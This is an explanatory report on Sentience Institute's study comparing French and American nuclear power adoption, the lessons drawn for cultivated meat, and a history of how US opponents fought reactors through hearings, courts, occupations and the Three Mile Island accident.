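# Sentience Institute on US opposition to nuclear power and its lessons for sentience advocacy

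## What Sentience Institute has published on nuclear power and social movements

Sentience Institute (SI) is a nonprofit think tank that studies how societies come to give moral weight to beings they once ignored. Its founders, Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (who now write as Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis), launched it in June 2017. Both came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the launch statement, they said they wanted a society that fully considers the interests of every sentient being, whatever its species or "substrate" (the material that a mind runs on).

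Much of the early research at Sentience Institute (SI) was historical. Its staff wanted evidence about which kinds of advocacy work, but SI notes that experiments rarely measure long-term changes in behaviour or how people in groups affect each other. So they also studied past campaigns and technologies, including nuclear power. Power stations began using fission in the mid-1950s. In the United States, opponents fought reactors site by site, and a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 seemed to confirm their fears. Nuclear plants never supplied more than 21% of the country's electricity. Animal advocates might study this history to learn how to promote a new technology, such as a meat substitute, or how to stop one, and nearly everything SI has written about nuclear power serves the first purpose.

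All of this work builds on the idea of the moral circle, the boundary around the entities whose interests count. W. E. H. Lecky introduced the idea in 1869 and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in 1981. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* (2023) depicts the circle as concentric rings, with full consideration at the centre, discounted consideration further out and none beyond the edge. In practice, the boundaries are less regular. Americans, for example, give the bald eagle, a national symbol, protection that few other birds receive. Moral circle expansion means extending moral consideration to beings previously left out. SI cares mainly about the circle drawn by laws, policies and norms, and less about what individuals privately feel, so it is interested in how governments and companies change course.

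Sentience advocacy is campaigning for sentient beings that cannot campaign for themselves. SI began with farmed animals, which *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021) describes as an important, tractable and neglected cause. In late 2020, SI added artificial sentience, the capacity of an artificial system to have experiences that are good or bad for it. It reasoned that digital minds would be easy to create and copy, so they could greatly outnumber biological ones in the far future, and that hardly any other organisation was working on their moral and social inclusion.

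### Technologies and movements

SI's historical work consists of technology adoption studies, which examine how a new product gets from the laboratory into general use, and social movement studies, which examine how campaigners win. The movement studies take the campaigners' standpoint, while the technology studies take that of the firms and supporters who want the product to spread, for whom the campaigners are part of the problem. SI studied nuclear power as a case of technology adoption, so it treats the American anti-nuclear movement as an obstacle.

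J. Mohorčich, a political scientist, led the research on technology. The nuclear study, edited by Jacy Reese Anthis, was the first to appear, on 28 November 2017. *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption of Clean Meat?* (Mohorčich, 2017) compares France, which came to rely on reactors, with the United States, which did not. It applies the comparison to "clean meat", now usually called cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells outside an animal. Most earlier researchers had asked whether shoppers would buy it. Mohorčich asked about institutional adoption, in which governments, companies and other large buyers decide to take up a technology, as when a college cafeteria or an army changes its supplier.

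The number of animals involved explains the interest. Mohorčich took the lowest available estimates of yearly deaths (56 billion farmed land animals, 37 billion farmed fish, 970 billion wild fish and another 448 billion fish turned into meal and oil) and assumed that animal-free meat would cut the total by 60%. Bringing widespread adoption forward by one year would then spare about 907 billion animals. Fish make up about 96% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the new products replace fish as well as beef and chicken.

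Sentience Institute then studied genetically modified (GM) foods and biofuels. Kelly Anthis (2017) explains the choice in *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support*. GM crops were a recent and controversial food technology that some countries had adopted and others had not. Biofuels had thrived in Silicon Valley, as cultivated meat was then doing, before leading companies such as Amyris fell far short of their ambitions. Mohorčich and Reese also published the GM research in the journal *Appetite*, as *Cell-cultured meat* (2019).

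The series stopped after these three studies. Mohorčich took a post at Lehman College in New York in 2019 and became an adviser to SI, and Jacy Reese Anthis (2019) reported in *Technology Case Studies Update* that SI had no immediate plans for more studies of the same type. Anthis thought the three studies had produced significantly more useful insights than SI expected, and that the easy gains were gone. Solar power, LED lighting and indoor farming were candidates for a fourth study, but many of the remaining options seemed less similar to cultivated meat. Anthis preferred to start future studies from a specific question, such as how sellers of artificial diamonds kept customers from seeing them as fakes.

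Anthis also conceded that the three studies' findings overlapped only a little. Biofuels failed before they became cheap enough to compete, whereas nuclear power and GM crops ran into trouble later, once there was a market for them. Most of the nuclear lessons are therefore supported only by the nuclear case.

### The movement studies and their authors

SI's first movement study, by Kelly Anthis, came out in December 2017, within days of the nuclear report. It covers the British campaign that ended the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and chattel slavery in 1833. Jamie Harris, a researcher at SI, wrote most of the later studies, including those on US prisoners' rights (July 2020) and on Fair Trade (April 2021), which certifies goods bought from poor producers on better terms.

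*Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, June 2021) synthesizes five SI studies: the three on British antislavery, US prisoners' rights and Fair Trade, and two more on the American campaigns against abortion and against the death penalty, with a short look at Europe.

Sentience Institute's summary of 2022 also lists Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research*, SI's first historical case study for its work on AI. This one is a largely descriptive history of an academic field whose strands rarely cited one another until the 2010s. It ends with four strategies for helping the field grow.

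None of these is about nuclear power, and no study by Harris of the US anti-nuclear movement has turned up. The closest material is in the notes to a methodological post, *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature* (Harris, 2019). The notes discuss Bill Moyer's *Doing Democracy*, a guide for activists with a chapter on the movement against nuclear energy. Harris complains that Moyer's case studies assert causes without analysing them. The notes also cite Marco Giugni's comparison of ecology, antinuclear and peace movements for its account of the scholarly debate on what makes protest effective. Harris draws no lesson about nuclear power from either book.

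SI's lessons about nuclear power come from Mohorčich and concern cultivated meat, because Mohorčich was writing three years before SI took up artificial sentience. Harris's advice is based on other movements, so anyone who applies it to the fight over reactors is making their own inference. A separate group, AI Impacts, also has a nuclear case study, which is easy to confuse with SI's. AI Impacts' *nuclear power* is part of a project on "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because of the harms to others.

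SI has since moved away from historical research. Its recent work is mostly surveys and experiments on digital minds, systems that appear to reason, feel or act for themselves. Neither *2024 End of Year Summary* (Jacy Reese Anthis, 2024) nor *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists a new movement study.

### How SI builds a case study

*Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method. Researchers choose a movement partly for its comparability, or how closely it resembles the movement that hopes to learn from it. They then read existing work by historians and social scientists, and go to primary sources only to fill gaps. Kelly Anthis, for example, searched parliamentary records for details about antislavery that historians had had no reason to look for. Harris favours this approach because a small organisation can extract lessons from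 existing books much faster than from archives.

The approach has a drawback, which Harris partly acknowledges. SI wants to know what caused a movement to succeed, and Harris found that historians often address that question without much rigour. Hal Rothman's history of American environmentalism, for example, attributes the movement to post-war prosperity without directly supporting the claim. Harris concluded that SI should be sceptical of historians' opinions and concentrate on the hard evidence they report. That seems right, but historians also choose which evidence to report, and a researcher who works from secondary sources can only partly correct for that.

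SI does not judge in its case studies whether a movement was right, so it can study the tactics of abortion opponents without taking a side on abortion. Similarly, an animal advocate could learn from anti-nuclear campaigners while believing that they did harm.

The reports also separate the chronology from the lessons. By Harris's count, the antislavery study has roughly 41,000 words, of which 61% are historical narrative and the rest analysis. Harris warns that when a sentence about a new law comes just before one about changed behaviour, the reader should not assume that the law caused the change. Causal claims belong mainly in the analysis, as "strategic implications", which are claims about what works in advocacy that the case gives some evidence for. SI deliberately sets a low bar for these. It lists implications that its own staff may reject after weighing all the other evidence, because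 publishing only the ones they agree with would mislead. The reports try to establish that a cause was probably present, but they don't usually measure how much it contributed.

This is why Harris puts so little weight on any single case. The anti-abortion study suggested that a movement can gain substantial resources by allying itself with the leaders of a well-organised group that shares some of its values. But when SI looked for the same pattern in the campaign against the death penalty, it found that formal alignment with religious leaders did not necessarily bring much support from them or their congregations.

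Harris's remedy in the synthesis was to pool SI's five studies with other researchers' work on children's rights, environmentalism, climate change and antislavery outside Britain, about ten studies in all. Each movement received scores for its success, the share of its resources that went to various tactics, and its position on choices such as confrontation or cooperation. The success score was the average of four others, which covered change in institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and how far the targeted institutions accepted the movement. Harris then calculated Spearman correlations, which show whether movements that rank high on one score also tend to rank high on another, and tested them at the usual 5% significance threshold.

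These numbers are less reliable than they look. The scores for tactics are Harris's own rough impressions. With ten cases, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a moderate but real effect. A researcher who tests many pairs of variables should also expect about one in twenty unrelated pairs to appear significant by chance. Harris acknowledges the limits of small samples and supplements the statistics with findings that recur across the individual studies.

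Mohorčich's nuclear report predates this written method by more than three years and only partly fits it. It relies on secondary sources, including James Jasper's and Gabrielle Hecht's accounts of French nuclear policy. It also mixes history with advice more freely than the later movement studies do. For example, a passage on French bureaucracy leads into speculation about how centralised cultivated meat will be. To Mohorčich's credit, the report includes a section on reasons to doubt its analysis, including that nuclear power may be a poor analogy for meat.

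Mohorčich joined SI in early October 2017 and the nuclear power report came out before the end of November, but Kelly Anthis thought a movement study should take between two and nine months of full-time work. Anthis also wrote that the nuclear findings mainly strengthened the case for strategies SI already thought promising, and worried that such confirmation is less valuable than a surprising finding.

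## Why nuclear power spread in France and stalled in the United States

In October 1973, Arab oil producers began cutting output because of American support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War. By January 1974 a barrel of oil cost $11.65, up from $2.90. Mohorčich compares what France and the United States did next. In the early 1970s, France got over half of its electricity from oil-burning plants. By 1990 it got 75% from reactors, while the nuclear share in the United States never passed 21%.

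In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced without open debate that France would build 80 reactors in twenty years. An official committee had recommended what seemed to be the most French industry could manage, and according to a popular rumour, the government took three days to accept. France eventually built 59 reactors.

Mohorčich compares this with Project Independence, Richard Nixon's programme for energy self-sufficiency, which supposedly aimed to build 1,000 American reactors by 2000. Mohorčich cites no source for the number, and Nixon did not mention it when launching the programme. Nixon (1973), in *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated reactors, to cut the time needed to bring a plant into service from ten years to six. According to Holl, Anders and Buck (1986),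 in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the programme's final report a year later called for nuclear power to make up 30–40% of generating capacity within ten or fifteen years and more than half by the next century.

The figure of 1,000 probably comes from an AEC forecast. Congress's auditing office reported that in 1974 the AEC expected 1,090 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (GAO 1979), and a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. The figure is therefore roughly right as an official expectation, but it was a guess about what American utilities would build, whereas Messmer could direct a state-owned utility. The American ambitions also predated the oil shock. In April 1973, six months before the embargo, Nixon passed on to Congress an estimate that reactors would supply over half the country's electricity by 2000.

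The United States had 112 operating reactors in 1991, nearly twice the French total, but they supplied a much larger country.

### Fuel and government

Mohorčich starts with fuel supplies. France had little coal and almost no oil (it typically produced 20,000 to 30,000 barrels a day), so expensive imports threatened its economy and security. The United States still produced 9.2 million barrels a day in 1973 and had plenty of coal. Mohorčich quotes a historian's estimate that imported oil met 75% of French energy needs in 1973 and 35% of American ones. The 35% looks like a share of oil consumption rather than of all energy, since GAO put imported oil and gas together at 22.2% of US energy use in 1978. If so, the gap between the two countries was even larger than Mohorčich thought.

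The other part of the explanation is political. Opposition to a reactor usually starts near the proposed site. Local groups then join with groups elsewhere and try to influence higher levels of government. American representatives saw their job as carrying constituents' views to Washington. In France, according to the sociologist Alain Touraine, local representatives were expected to explain the national government's wishes to citizens. Senior French officials, trained in a few elite schools, had little reason to listen to protesters. France had an anti-nuclear movement too, but it could not turn protest into effective political opposition.

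This is plausible, though most polls in the years after Messmer's announcement found that around 60% of the French public supported nuclear power. Mohorčich suspects that familiarity helped, because people in countries with reactors tend to have more confidence in those who run and regulate them. But the causation could also run the other way, since reactors are easier to build where people already trust the government.

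Centralisation also made construction simpler. France picked one American reactor design and had one utility run the system, while American utilities ordered many different designs. So France might have built faster than the United States even if nobody in either country had protested. Comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of excluding protesters and standardising reactors, and both came from the same institutions.

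Leaders' personal choices also mattered. Mohorčich relies on the sociologist James Jasper, who argued that leaders in both countries had to decide which argument to believe. Messmer could make an elegant announcement shortly before a possible election, while an American president would have had to push through complicated changes to utility finance.

### Three Mile Island

Mohorčich argues that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed no one, mattered because it appeared to confirm what opponents had been saying, and they were already in a position to use it politically. An accident alone was not enough to stall nuclear power. A French reactor at Saint-Laurent partly melted down in 1969, and the main effect was to help discredit its gas-graphite design in favour of the light-water reactors that France went on to build. French support for nuclear power fell to 46% just after the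 Chernobyl disaster of 1986 but was rising again six months later.

The timing is a problem for this account. According to GAO, official forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 2000 had been falling for years:

| Forecast made | Expected capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,090 |
| 1976 | 450–800 |
| Just before Three Mile Island | 300–380 |

Expectations for nuclear power had dropped by about two-thirds before the Three Mile Island accident. GAO attributed the drop partly to doubts about waste, weapons, cost and safety, and partly to lower forecasts of electricity demand. Demand grew by 7.2% a year from 1960 to 1973, but by less than 1% between 1973 and 1975. A year after the accident, Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* also traced the industry's troubles to slower demand growth and rising construction costs that predated the accident. Three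 Mile Island probably made a recovery harder, but it didn't cause the boom to end.

### Lessons for cultivated meat

Sentience Institute wanted cultivated meat to succeed, so in its analogy cultivated meat corresponds to nuclear power, farmed meat to oil, and the anti-nuclear movement to whoever might organise against cultivated meat. The institute's review of 2017 explicitly paired nuclear energy with animal-free meat as the "advocate-favored" products.

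Under the heading "What can the US case teach us?", Mohorčich mostly discusses the conditions for adoption. The United States produces most of the meat it eats, as it does most of the oil it uses. In 2015 Americans ate 11.25 billion kilograms of beef and produced 10.75 billion. Fear of depending on foreign food is therefore unlikely to push the country towards cultivated meat.

Mohorčich also warns that countries that adopt a technology early often pay more. The United States rushed into nuclear power before the technology was mature, and France later borrowed a light-water design that worked. Early adopters of cultivated meat may likewise face high costs, while later ones buy cheaper second-generation technology.

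On this reasoning, the best early targets are countries that import their food and are good at engineering. Mohorčich's main example was Singapore, which imported around 90% of its food and whose government Mohorčich called "notoriously centralized, authoritarian, and technocratic". Faunalytics' *Comparing Clean Meat To The Adoption Of Nuclear Power* made the general point that governments with less emphasis on openness and representation may be better placed to avoid opposition. This should make animal advocates uneasy, because such governments can ignore them as well as opponents of cultivated meat.

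The French case also suggested that advocates could help a substitute by making the existing product scarcer or more expensive. Mohorčich's best evidence for this is California's welfare rules for hens, which took effect in January 2015. By July 2016 the state had about 35% fewer laying hens than it would otherwise have had. Eggs cost about 22% more over roughly the same period, although the gap later narrowed as producers elsewhere made up part of the shortfall. Higher prices would let an egg substitute compete sooner. A sudden "meat shock", such as one caused by disease or bad weather, could do the same for cultivated meat on a larger scale, but only if production were ready to expand when it came.

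#### The advice on safety

Mohorčich advises against dwelling on safety, even to rebut false claims, because technical explanations of why a product is safe are likely to backfire. This advice comes from a discussion of public narratives, and little of the evidence is about American reactors. Hans Mathias Kepplinger, who studied German press coverage of technology, argued that talking about safety reminds people of dangers without equipping them to follow the argument. Kepplinger cited experiments in which support for fluoride in drinking water fell once the subject was discussed, even when people heard good arguments in favour.

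The American example is a 1957 AEC report, intended partly to show how unlikely a major reactor accident was. Activists and the public seized on its projected casualties, including 3,400 deaths in one scenario. This is only one case, and Mohorčich took it partly from Ralph Nader and John Abbotts's book *The Menace of Atomic Energy*. It also involved an alarming number, which most explanations of food safety would not.

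Kepplinger's evidence on the press is weaker than it first appears. In Germany between 1975 and 1986, coverage of nuclear power in three publications correlated with later public opinion at 0.47 to 0.71, and Kepplinger concluded that the press had shaped opinion. But the lag was three years for one publication, two for another and one for the third. With only twelve years of data, trying several lags could easily produce a decent correlation by chance.

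Experiments on cultivated meat offer some indirect support for the advice. In a study of 480 consumers reported by the trade publication Perishable News, those who saw cultivated meat presented as a high-tech innovation felt more negative about it than those who read about its benefits to society or its similarity to ordinary meat. In *Animal sentience messages outperform health safety messages in promoting cultivated meat*, British pet owners responded better to messages about animals' sentience than to messages about health safety. Both results suggest that companies should lead with something other than technology or safety. Neither shows that a safety message does harm, since a less persuasive message can still be better than none.

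The nuclear lesson is also in tension with SI's next study, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us...?* (Mohorčich, 2018), which found that a reputation for secrecy and aggression had hurt the companies behind GM crops. Columbia Climate School's *Will Cultivated Meat Be the Next GMO?* accordingly advises cultivated meat producers to open their processes to independent research. A company could probably follow both pieces of advice by publishing its safety data and leaving safety out of its advertising. But a company that took the nuclear lesson too literally might look as though it had something to hide.

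### Reasons for doubt

Mohorčich noted that cultivated meat might not replace farmed meat even if it sells well. After 1973, nuclear power took market share from oil in electricity generation, yet the amount of oil sold to power stations rose slightly because the whole market was growing. A similar pattern in meat would matter a lot for animals, because farmed meat could lose market share without fewer animals being killed.

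Predictions about technology are also poor, especially beyond ten or fifteen years. Mohorčich imagined cultivated meat dominating the middle of this century, then facing competition from a technique such as insect farming, which would be safer and cleaner but involve more animal suffering. That technique would still be fairly expensive, but its price would be falling.

Meat may be too different from electricity for the comparison to hold. Consumers matter more in food because few people choose their power supply the way they choose what to eat. A failure at a meat factory would be smaller and less dramatic than a reactor accident, but people eat the product, and Mohorčich was unsure how they would judge that kind of risk.

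SI was sometimes more confident than its researcher, Mohorčich. Its review of 2017 listed as a finding that centralised development can be very useful for technologies that serve the public interest. Mohorčich had expected cultivated meat to be less centralised than nuclear power, but was unsure how much centralisation would matter and suggested that a messy variety of products might even help.

The three technology studies had little overlap, but Anthis still found many of their lessons compelling in 2019. SI had begun with whole case histories because little research existed on why technologies succeed or fail. For future work, Anthis preferred to go question by question. A study could take a problem such as how to avoid a "winter" of falling investment and draw evidence from many technologies, perhaps using a large spreadsheet of past cases. This seems like the right way to check the nuclear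 lessons. For instance, comparing two countries can't settle whether accidents do more damage when they confirm an existing fear, but comparing fifty technologies might.

### Cultivated meat since the forecast

In December 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of cultivated meat, a chicken product from the American company Eat Just. This was a success for a forecast made three years earlier. Dependence on imports looks like a poor guide to which countries approved it next. The United States allowed two companies to sell cultivated chicken in June 2023, and Australia and New Zealand, both large meat exporters, permitted a cultivated quail product in 2025. Approval also requires much less than the institutional adoption Mohorčich had in mind.

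American opposition to cultivated meat then followed the nuclear pattern only in part. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas passed bans in 2025, with those in Indiana and Texas limited to two years. These laws fit the argument about decentralised government very well, since state politicians blocked a product that federal regulators had allowed. But an economic interest and a sympathetic legislature were enough to pass them without any outbreak of illness, which fits badly with the argument about accidents. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented that state's ban as a defence of farmers and ranchers.

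Mohorčich had thought opposition from the meat industry less likely because Tyson had invested in the plant-based company Beyond Meat, and Cargill in the cultivated meat company Memphis Meats. This was partly right, since the Meat Institute, which represents meat packers and processors, opposed Florida's ban on cultivated meat. But Mohorčich treated processors and ranchers as a single industry, even though ranchers mostly can't add cultivated meat to their supply chains the way processors can.

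An accident could still make things worse, because it could confirm fears people already have. Columbia Climate School describes scepticism about safety, "unnaturalness" and opaque corporate practices. Hamilton, in *Cultivated Meat*, expects the public to associate all cultivated meat with GM food if any of it is genetically modified.

The bans' implications for demand are less clear. Most people in states that have banned cultivated meat had never had a chance to buy it. Bruce Friedrich, founder of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, doubts that bans in some places are much evidence either way about whether consumers will adopt cultivated meat. *Consumer perceptions of lab-grown cells* (Szendrő, 2025) reviewed research from 2020 to 2024 and still described consumer acceptance as uncertain.

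## How opponents fought US reactors and how much they changed

American opponents of nuclear power had openings that French protesters lacked. A utility had to announce a site, then apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, and the public could contest both applications. State officials set its prices. It could also lose in court or in a public vote, or fail to raise money on the bond market. Opponents tried to use nearly all of these openings.

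### Sites and hearings

The first important fight was over Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco where Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) announced a reactor in 1958. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, write that residents objected first that the plant would spoil the scenery and later that it would be unsafe. By 1963 their association had grown from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000. PG&E gave up in 1964, just after the AEC's own staff judged the site unsuitable. That judgment helped the opponents, as did the site's location next to the San Andreas fault.

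PG&E learned from the campaign that stopped its reactor on the headland at Bodega Bay. It dropped its plans for another scenic site, Nipomo Dunes, and in return the Sierra Club, its main opponent, supported a plant at Diablo Canyon, also on the California coast. Both Diablo Canyon reactors were supplying power by 1986.

Many later opponents worked as intervenors, parties to a licensing hearing who contest the licence. Their best opportunity came from the AEC's own research. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying, so it needs emergency water if the normal coolant escapes. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had let the coolant escape, without reaching the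 core.

Walker (2004) points out in *Three Mile Island* that the model differed from a real reactor in size and design. But the AEC had no full-scale test to compare it with, and tried to keep the results quiet while it wrote interim safety rules. The news leaked, and public hearings began in January 1972.

Daniel Ford, the intervenors' technical expert, had been a graduate student in economics. He and Henry Kendall, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, largely ran the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which had only 200 to 300 members. The hearing board spent almost a full day on whether Ford was qualified to question witnesses. Ford then asked Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor research, technical questions that Shaw could not answer.

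The hearings probably did more damage by exposing doubts within the government. Several AEC regulators and researchers at national laboratories thought the interim rules might not give enough protection. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. Unlike the intervenors, most of these experts did not think the rules were indefensible. The final rule, adopted at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. This was a real tightening, but it fell far short of the halt to licensing that critics had demanded.

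Kendall and Ford also wanted more press coverage, so in November 1972 they recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader soon told about three million television viewers that the risks of nuclear power outweighed its benefits. This brought the UCS the attention it wanted, but Nader came to take a harder line than the UCS did. At a conference Nader organised in 1974, the audience groaned when Kendall opposed an immediate moratorium.

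Eminent scientists also supported the industry. In January 1975, 34 of them, including 11 Nobel laureates, declared that there was no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. Nader came to their press conference with a letter from eight scientists, five of them laureates, who opposed a massive speed-up in construction. Reporters could therefore see that physicists disagreed, even without being able to judge the physics.

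Intervention slowed some projects, but less than the industry claimed. The time needed to plan and build a reactor rose from about seven years in 1967 to ten or eleven by the end of the 1970s. Walker cites a 1979 Congressional Budget Office conclusion that about 80% of the delay reported for reactors under construction came from private-sector events or decisions unrelated to the regulator's rulings. These included strikes, material shortages, financing problems and utilities' decisions to postpone.

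### Courts and state legislatures

Opponents won their broadest court victory in a case about Calvert Cliffs, a pair of reactors under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before acting. The AEC had decided that its hearing boards would consider harms other than radiation, such as the effect of warm waste water on a river, only if somebody raised them. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh these harms itself. The decision applied to every reactor under construction or under review in the country. But the AEC could still approve a reactor after weighing the harm, and both Calvert Cliffs reactors opened.

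The Supreme Court limited this kind of litigation in 1978, in a case about the Vermont Yankee plant. The same appeals court had overturned an AEC rule on nuclear waste because it thought the agency's procedures were inadequate. The justices unanimously held that judges may not make an agency add procedures that Congress has not required. Opponents could still argue in court that the evidence did not support an agency's decision.

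In June 1976, California voters rejected Proposition 15 by two to one. The measure could have closed the state's existing reactors. Shortly before the vote, however, the legislature had passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. PG&E challenged the law, arguing that only federal regulators could decide matters of nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed about safety but upheld the law because California had defended it on economic grounds. The state had argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, or might cost its customers far more than they expected.

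States could therefore refuse new reactors if they gave a reason other than radiation safety. This victory came out of a campaign that had lost badly at the polls. It was probably the opponents' most durable legal win, since the country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations.

### Seabrook

Some opponents concluded that hearings and lawsuits would never stop a reactor. In July 1976, activists from across New England founded the Clamshell Alliance to block two reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire. They took their method from Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people occupied a reactor site in 1975 and the government eventually abandoned the plant.

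Police arrested 18 people at the first Seabrook occupation, in August 1976, and 180 at the second, three weeks later. At the third, which began on 30 April 1977, they arrested 1,414. Many protesters refused bail and spent two weeks in National Guard armouries, which brought them national press coverage. About three dozen similar protest groups formed around the country within a year.

The Alliance made its decisions by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986) draws on fieldwork at the Alliance's meetings to explain why members kept this rule despite all the trouble it caused. They saw nuclear power as a way for industry and government to dominate ordinary people, and believed an organisation that overruled its own minority would be doing the same thing.

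Consensus decision-making worked well in the armouries, where the protesters had a common opponent and plenty of time. It failed in 1978, when the state offered the site for a legal three-day rally in place of a fourth occupation. The offer came too late for every local group to discuss it, but the coordinating committee accepted because nearby landowners were frightened and the Alliance was losing their support. About 20,000 people came, including many local residents who would have stayed away from an illegal protest. Many members felt betrayed, even though the rally was a success by the usual measures.

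At a meeting in January 1979, members passed none of 55 proposals. In March, they agreed to accept a 90% majority when consensus failed. By June they were deadlocked again over whether cutting a fence counted as violence. Those who favoured cutting it formed a separate group, which brought 3,000 people to the site that October and 1,800 the following May. Police drove them back both times, using water cannon and tear gas in October. Both organisations had disbanded by the end of 1981.

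The utility cancelled one of the two Seabrook reactors. The other began operating in 1990, and the main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, an account by a former member, gives the movement a good deal of credit for the industry's collapse. It also describes the movement's less famous campaign against raising electricity prices to pay for construction. In 1978 New Hampshire voters replaced their pro-nuclear governor with Hugh Gallen, who had campaigned against those increases. His election may have hurt the company more than the occupations did, because a utility that cannot charge customers for an unfinished plant has to borrow more.

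### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, while instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators did not realise they were losing coolant, and they cut back the emergency water because another instrument suggested the system was too full. The core overheated and partly melted.

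The intervenors of 1972 were right that a loss of coolant was a serious danger. But they and the AEC argued largely about whether emergency water would reach the core and whether computer models could predict what it would do there, while at Three Mile Island the water was flowing until operators turned it down.

The measured harm was very small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Nobody at the edge of the site could have received more than 100 millirem, roughly a year's natural background radiation there. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators usually assume, these figures imply about one extra cancer death among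 the two million. The NRC has an interest in the answer, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also concluded that the effects on physical health were negligible.

The regulatory response was much larger. The NRC changed its requirements for operator training, control-room instruments, equipment and emergency planning, and stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Public distrust also grew. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident, and anti-nuclear protests peaked that year.

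### Did the opponents stop the reactors?

Utilities cancelled 108 of the 237 reactors they planned after 1953, about 46%. The statistical evidence is too limited to credit the anti-nuclear movement with all of these cancellations.

Piazza and Perretti studied protest in 2,025 counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor, using 58,734 yearly observations from 1960 to 1995. Each cancelled reactor nearby was associated with a 27% increase in anti-nuclear protest, and each completed reactor with a 14% decrease. Completions were also associated with a 2.3% increase in protest about other causes. Piazza and Perretti conclude that activists are encouraged when they win and move to other campaigns when they lose.

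These results concern how company decisions affected protest, so they can't show whether protest caused the cancellations. The study also counts a cancellation as a victory even if the utility had run out of money. Protests and cancellations both became more common in the late 1970s, so a national trend could explain part of the association. The main model adjusts for the previous year's national protests but does not include a separate effect for each year. A simpler model that does include one gave similar results, which somewhat eases this concern. But the dataset contains only 341 anti-nuclear protests, all taken from the *New York Times*, so a few counties with many protests could strongly affect the results.

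There is better evidence that protest cost companies money. State commissions decide what rate of return a utility may earn on its assets. *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain* (2021) reports that anti-nuclear protests led commissions to approve lower returns, especially where politicians and regulators sympathised with the protesters. A lower return makes it harder to raise capital for any project, so protesters could weaken a company without winning the argument about its reactor. However, an expensive and troubled project might both draw protests and make regulators sceptical, which could explain some of the result.

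Contrary to the usual account, Adair (2001) argues in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* that changes in financial and energy markets started the industry's decline before the protest movement arose. In this account, politicians and the industry then publicly defended nuclear power, which gave people a visible target and a shared sense of injustice.

The dates fit this account of mass protest quite well. Utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. By November 1975 they had postponed 122 of the 191 they were planning or building, and cancelled nine. The Clamshell Alliance formed only in July 1976. But Adair's argument fits the opposition as a whole less well, since Bodega Bay, Calvert Cliffs and most of the emergency-cooling dispute came while the industry was still growing.

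The oil crisis raised the price of the fuel that utilities burned in their other plants, which drained their cash. It also worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive, and the recession that followed contributed to the slowdown in electricity demand. Utilities postponed coal plants too, but the crisis hurt reactors more because so much of their cost comes before they produce any power. At 10% interest, a one-year delay to a plant with $1 billion already borrowed costs another $100 million. The same legal challenge could therefore do far more damage in 1978 than in 1967.

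Construction costs had been rising fast. For example, in 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $66 million, or about $130 per kilowatt of capacity. The reactor that later melted down at Three Mile Island began commercial operation at the end of 1978 and cost about $700 million, or nearly $780 per kilowatt, while consumer prices had only roughly doubled since 1963. The comparison exaggerates the increase because General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek, but the rise would be steep even if the starting price had been much higher.

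Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism*, a pro-nuclear opinion piece, argues that activists massively increased costs by stoking fears about radiation, though it doesn't estimate how much. Activists surely caused some of the increase. But utilities were ordering reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when they had experience operating reactors of only up to about 200, so regulators would probably have found expensive problems even without protests.

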